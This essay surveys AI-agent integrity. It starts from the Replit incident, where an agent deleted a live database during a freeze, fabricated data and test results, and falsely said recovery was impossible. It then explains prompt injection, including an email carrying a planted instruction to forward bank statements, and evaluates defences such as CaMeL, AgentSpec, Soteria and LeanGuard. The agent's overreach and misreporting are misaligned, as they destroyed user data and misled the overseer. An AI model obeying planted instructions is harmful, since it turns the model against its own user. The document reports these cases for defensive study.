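Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its false statement about recovery or did not know what recovery options were available. SaaStr reported that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which supports the second explanation.

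It is also unclear why the agent invented data. SFist (2025) reports Lemkin's accusation that it fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion, and the AI Incident Database also lists fabricated test results. But Lemkin had complained of fake data before he found the deletion, so at least some of the fabrication probably had another cause.

SaaStr and Masad agree that an agent working on a development version could change the production database, which held live data. This is the most important fact, and it does not depend on anything the agent wrote. Replit used a single database for development and production, which Lemkin had not realised.

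Data integrity failed in the broad sense, because the agent added false records and misreported the state of the backups. The narrow sense is harder to apply, because the agent's account had technical permission to delete the data but the user had withdrawn that permission in words. A guarantee like seL4's integrity theorem, which limits each component to its listed rights, would have held throughout the incident.

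### Four ordinary controls

Lemkin's freeze was a simple rule:

> G ( freeze → ¬ write )

The rule against changing data existed only as text in a conversation, so the agent could read it and still write to the database. A database can enforce the same rule if the agent's account is read-only. It then rejects every command from the agent that would change data, whatever the agent's reason for sending it.

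This is one of four controls that software companies used long before AI agents:

| Control | Effect in this case | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live data | The agent deletes only a test copy | A faulty change can still reach the live system when somebody releases it |
| Restricted permissions | The database rejects the deletion | The agent can misuse the permissions it needs for its work |
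| Backups that the agent cannot delete | The user restores the data, whatever the agent reports | Changes since the last backup may be lost |
| Logs that the agent cannot edit | The user can see which commands ran and which records the agent created | The log helps only if somebody reads it |

Within days, Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, easier restoration, and a planning mode that lets the agent discuss changes without making them. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation, and now explains how to restore a production database to a chosen point in time. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode enforces a freeze, because the agent can still make changes in its normal mode.

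Logs may be more useful than they seem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which evaluates AI models, contains no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident it lists.

### How often agents misbehave

The Replit incident is not unique. METR's catalogue includes 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. These counts can't be used to calculate a rate, because the catalogue omits some of the cheating METR found in its own tests and all the tasks that went well.

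Even a low rate would add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent cheats in 1 per cent of tasks, independently each time. The chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is:

> 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A company that gives an agent thousands of tasks should therefore plan for some cheating and limit what the agent can damage.

### When an agent obeys what it reads

An attacker can also make an agent misbehave by planting an instruction in an email, document or web page that the agent reads. Engineers call this prompt injection. A check for tampering does not detect it, because the text arrives exactly as its author wrote it.

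The weakness arises because a language model receives its user's request and everything it reads as one sequence of text, and nothing in the sequence reliably marks which parts have authority. Many developers train models to resist planted instructions, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. In March 2026, the security company Gray Swan reported on its news page, *Latest News*, that 464 people had made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models in a contest, and that every model failed against some of them.

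### Separating the plan from the data

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a defence called CaMeL, which does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts. CaMeL uses two language models, or two separate copies of one, and a program that runs between them and the tools:

- The planning model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that lists every step of the task.
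- An interpreter runs that program. It stores whatever the tools return in variables, and the planning model never reads their contents.
- When a step requires understanding untrusted text, such as summarising a letter, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
- Each value carries labels that record where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy for that tool.

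Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest email from a builder and send the summary to Julie, a colleague. The planning model writes:

> email = latest_email( from: builder )
>
> summary = quarantined_model( "Summarise this", email )
>
> send_email( to: Julie, body: summary )

An attacker has broken into the builder's account and added a line to the email telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address. The planning model has already written the program and never receives this line. The quarantined model does process it and may try to follow it, but it can only return text. No step in the program opens the bank statements or sends a second email, so the theft fails.

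### What the labels add

An attacker can still misuse a legitimate step in a fixed plan. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to an address given in the email, the plan would include a sending step, and the attacker could supply the address.

The labels deal with this. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use a simple scheme with two labels, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value made from two others takes the labels of both:

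> label( result ) = label( a ) ∪ label( b )

The sign ∪ means "everything in either set". A program therefore cannot remove a label by copying, shortening or rewording the data.

| Value | Source | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Julie's address | The user's own request | None |
| Email | An outside sender, to a private inbox | U, S |
| Summary | The quarantined model, from the email | U, S |
| An address found in the email | The quarantined model, from the email | U, S |

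A sensible policy for sending email might require that the recipient's address not carry the label U, and that a body labelled S go only to someone entitled to read it. The summary may go to Julie, because her address came from the user and she is entitled to read it. If the address had come from the email, the interpreter would block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

### The cost in completed tasks

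Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers have planted instructions in the data. The table's GPT-4o-mini results come from *AgentSys* (2026), and its GPT-5.2 results come from Garby and colleagues, who used only the banking tasks. Randori is their own agent.

| Defence | Model | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
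|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 0% |
| CaMeL without label checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with label checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |

CaMeL keeps plan and data separate even when the label checks are off, so neither of its results for GPT-5.2 describes an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues ran each of the banking set's 16 tasks only three times, so the 37.5 per cent has a margin of error of about 27 points. But a second model, MiMo-v2.5, also fell to 37.5 per cent with the checks on, so the loss is probably real.

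Peters-Gill and colleagues are more optimistic. In their tests of an extended CaMeL, the penalty tended to fall as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. But they ran these tests without any label policies, so their result covers only the penalty from separating the plan from the data. CaMeL also takes longer to run, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing the program, interpreting it, correcting its errors and calling the quarantined model.

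Much of the loss comes from tasks that need a data flow the policy forbids. For example, an agent cannot pay the bill described in a file if the policy bars untrusted text from influencing payments. Randori can complete such tasks because its planning model can endorse a particular flow, marking it as acceptable before the agent has read any outside data. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75 per cent of the tasks with endorsement and 62.5 per cent without it.

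### A false fact, a bad plan and a missing label

Endorsement also let through the two successful attacks on Randori. In both, the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. The agent did what the user asked, relying on false information. With endorsement switched off, the label check blocked the attack, but it would have blocked a genuine bill too. Garby and colleagues call this the semantic limit of such defences, and note that CaMeL's designers exclude the same attack from the scope of their defence.

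Julie's summary has the same weakness. The attacker could have written that the builder has changed banks and needs the deposit in a new account. The summary would repeat this accurately, and every label check would pass, because the labels control where the sentence can go without establishing whether it is true. Julie might then pay the attacker.

The plan itself can also be unsafe. In one banking task, the user tells the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, using any tool. With the label checks off, this gave the attacker back the control that CaMeL was designed to remove.

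Replit's agent deleted the database without any hostile text prompting it to. If a planning model wrote a delete command into a program for an honest user, the program would contain no untrusted data, so a policy that checked only where data came from would allow the deletion.

Finally, CaMeL's interpreter can fail to label data that depends on a secret. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the instruction that removes the mark never runs, so CaMeL does not label the mark as secret. If the agent emails an outsider only about customers marked as rich, the email can reveal that the balance is high.

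To rule out such leaks, Garby and colleagues built an interpreter and proved a noninterference theorem about it in the proof system Lean. Roughly, if two runs differ only in data that an observer may not see, the observer gets the same results with the same probabilities. The theorem does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a run finishes. It also assumes that the tool library labels its sources correctly, and its guarantee is weaker wherever a plan endorses untrusted data.

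### Rules for individual actions

Another type of defence checks what an agent is about to do, whatever the reason. In Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. A rule for Lemkin's freeze might look like this:

> trigger: database command
>
> check: freeze is on, and the command changes data
>
> enforce: stop

AgentSpec can also ask the user, carry out a set action, or have the model reconsider. It intercepts each action before it happens, like the monitor in a runtime assurance system, although stopping an agent is simpler than having a backup system fly an aircraft.

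Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. Without the rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions in some categories, but it carried out none once the rules were added. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every violation of traffic law.

The coding agent is closest to the Replit case. When asked to do risky things, it produced 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Another 58 were in two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the fault in question. Excluding those, the rules caught 91 per cent. Human reviewers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The agent refused every request to delete sensitive files, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would stop a deletion.

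These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

A later comparison with newer models in *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit. AgentSpec reduced policy violations in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task set, but never to zero. The developers of a competing system ran the comparison and had to set up AgentSpec for these tasks themselves.

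### Proving a plan before it runs

A rule that stops one action can leave an agent stranded halfway through a task. Soteria therefore checks the whole plan first. For example, an airline's policy might allow an agent to cancel a booking only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown. As a formula:

> for every cancellation c, there is an earlier check c′ of the same booking, with the result "not flown"

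The agent writes its plan as a set of steps and branches, and a program called Dafny tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys every rule. Dafny also tries to prove that each tool receives valid inputs and that the plan cannot get stuck. If the proof fails, the agent receives the reason and tries again. During the task, a monitor checks each tool call against the same rules, because the agent may depart from its plan.

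The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Completed with no guard | Completed with no guard and no violation | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations on any task with any of the four models tested. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The gain in completed tasks is more informative because the design doesn't guarantee it. The agent cost about 80 cents per airline task with Soteria and 32 cents without it.

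When the researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time, proving the plans reduced GPT-5.4-mini's violations on airline tasks from 13 to only 10, and adding the monitor reduced them to zero. The monitor prevents most of the violations, while the proof seems mainly to help an agent find a permitted way to finish.

### Proving the monitor

A monitor can contain mistakes of its own. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, wrote one in Lean and proved that it allows a tool call only when the policy does. Its decision has this form:

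> allow = permitted ∧ requirements met ∧ ¬ forbidden ∧ ¬ error

The last term means that the monitor blocks a call if any required evidence is missing or malformed. A requirement can also refer to past events, for example "the customer confirmed this exact change, and the agent has not yet used that confirmation".

The monitor takes its evidence from the database and a record of earlier events, not from the agent's claims. *NOMOS* (2026), which automatically turns written policies into checks, follows the same principle. The principle matters for an agent like Replit's, whose statements about its own work were unreliable. The monitor would have ignored a claim that Lemkin had approved the deletion.

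On customer-service tasks, five models made at least 33 forbidden changes in total without the LeanGuard monitor and none with it. They completed 72.7 per cent of the tasks without the monitor and 70.9 per cent with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

LeanGuard also reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent on a separate security test. But the agents in that test were allowed only to read data, so their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The telecom tasks are a fairer measure because they rarely required changing data. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75 per cent.

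Sankar and colleagues state that the proof assumes the policy is right, the software that reports the state of the database is accurate, and every important action passes through the monitor. The last assumption is a problem for a coding agent, which does much of its work through general commands that can have almost any effect. LeanGuard stops commands whose effects it cannot determine, so a coding agent under that rule could do very little. Restricting the agent's database account is simpler, because the database can identify exactly which commands change data.

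A monitor of tool calls also has no control over what an agent tells its user. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that did harm through the agent's reply succeeded 30.2 per cent of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0 per cent without it. The agent gave a reply of this kind when it falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore his data. He told Fortune that he should have challenged that claim.

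### Whether agents can have integrity

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that the trouble lies in the design of today's agents. The title refers to the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. Boyd's pilots could mostly trust their instruments, but an AI agent has to observe the internet, where anyone can write what it reads. The agent is useful largely because it reads so widely.

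Schneier and Raghavan think prompt injection may be unsolvable in current language models, because a model has no way to mark some words as more authoritative than others. If developers put special marks around trusted text, attackers can copy the marks. If developers add a second model as a check, attackers have two models to deceive. An agent can therefore have only two of three qualities: speed, intelligence and security. They conclude that integrity has to be part of the architecture from the start.

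Peters-Gill and colleagues, including Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, effectively reply to this essay, though they do not mention it. They agree that training a model or filtering its input provides no firm guarantee, and conclude that the system around the model should provide one by separating privileges, tracking data and placing checks on tools. They also show that these guarantees do not automatically hold when one protected agent instructs another.

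The reply is right about the second model. Adding it does not double the danger, because an attacker who completely deceives CaMeL's quarantined model still gains no access to the tools. CaMeL is the kind of architecture that Schneier and Raghavan call for, so their argument applies more strongly to language models themselves than to every agent built from them.

Their claim that security makes agents less useful is better supported. CaMeL's label checks prevented it from completing nearly half of the banking tasks, and Randori avoided most of that loss partly by trusting selected data. Better planning models may reduce the loss further, but they cannot eliminate it for tasks in which the user wants the agent to act on what a stranger says.

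Schneier and Raghavan also call for "semantic integrity", which would mean verifying the meaning of data as well as their origin. None of these defences provides it. If the builder's email gives a new bank account, CaMeL can keep that number from triggering a payment on its own, but somebody still has to phone the builder to confirm it.
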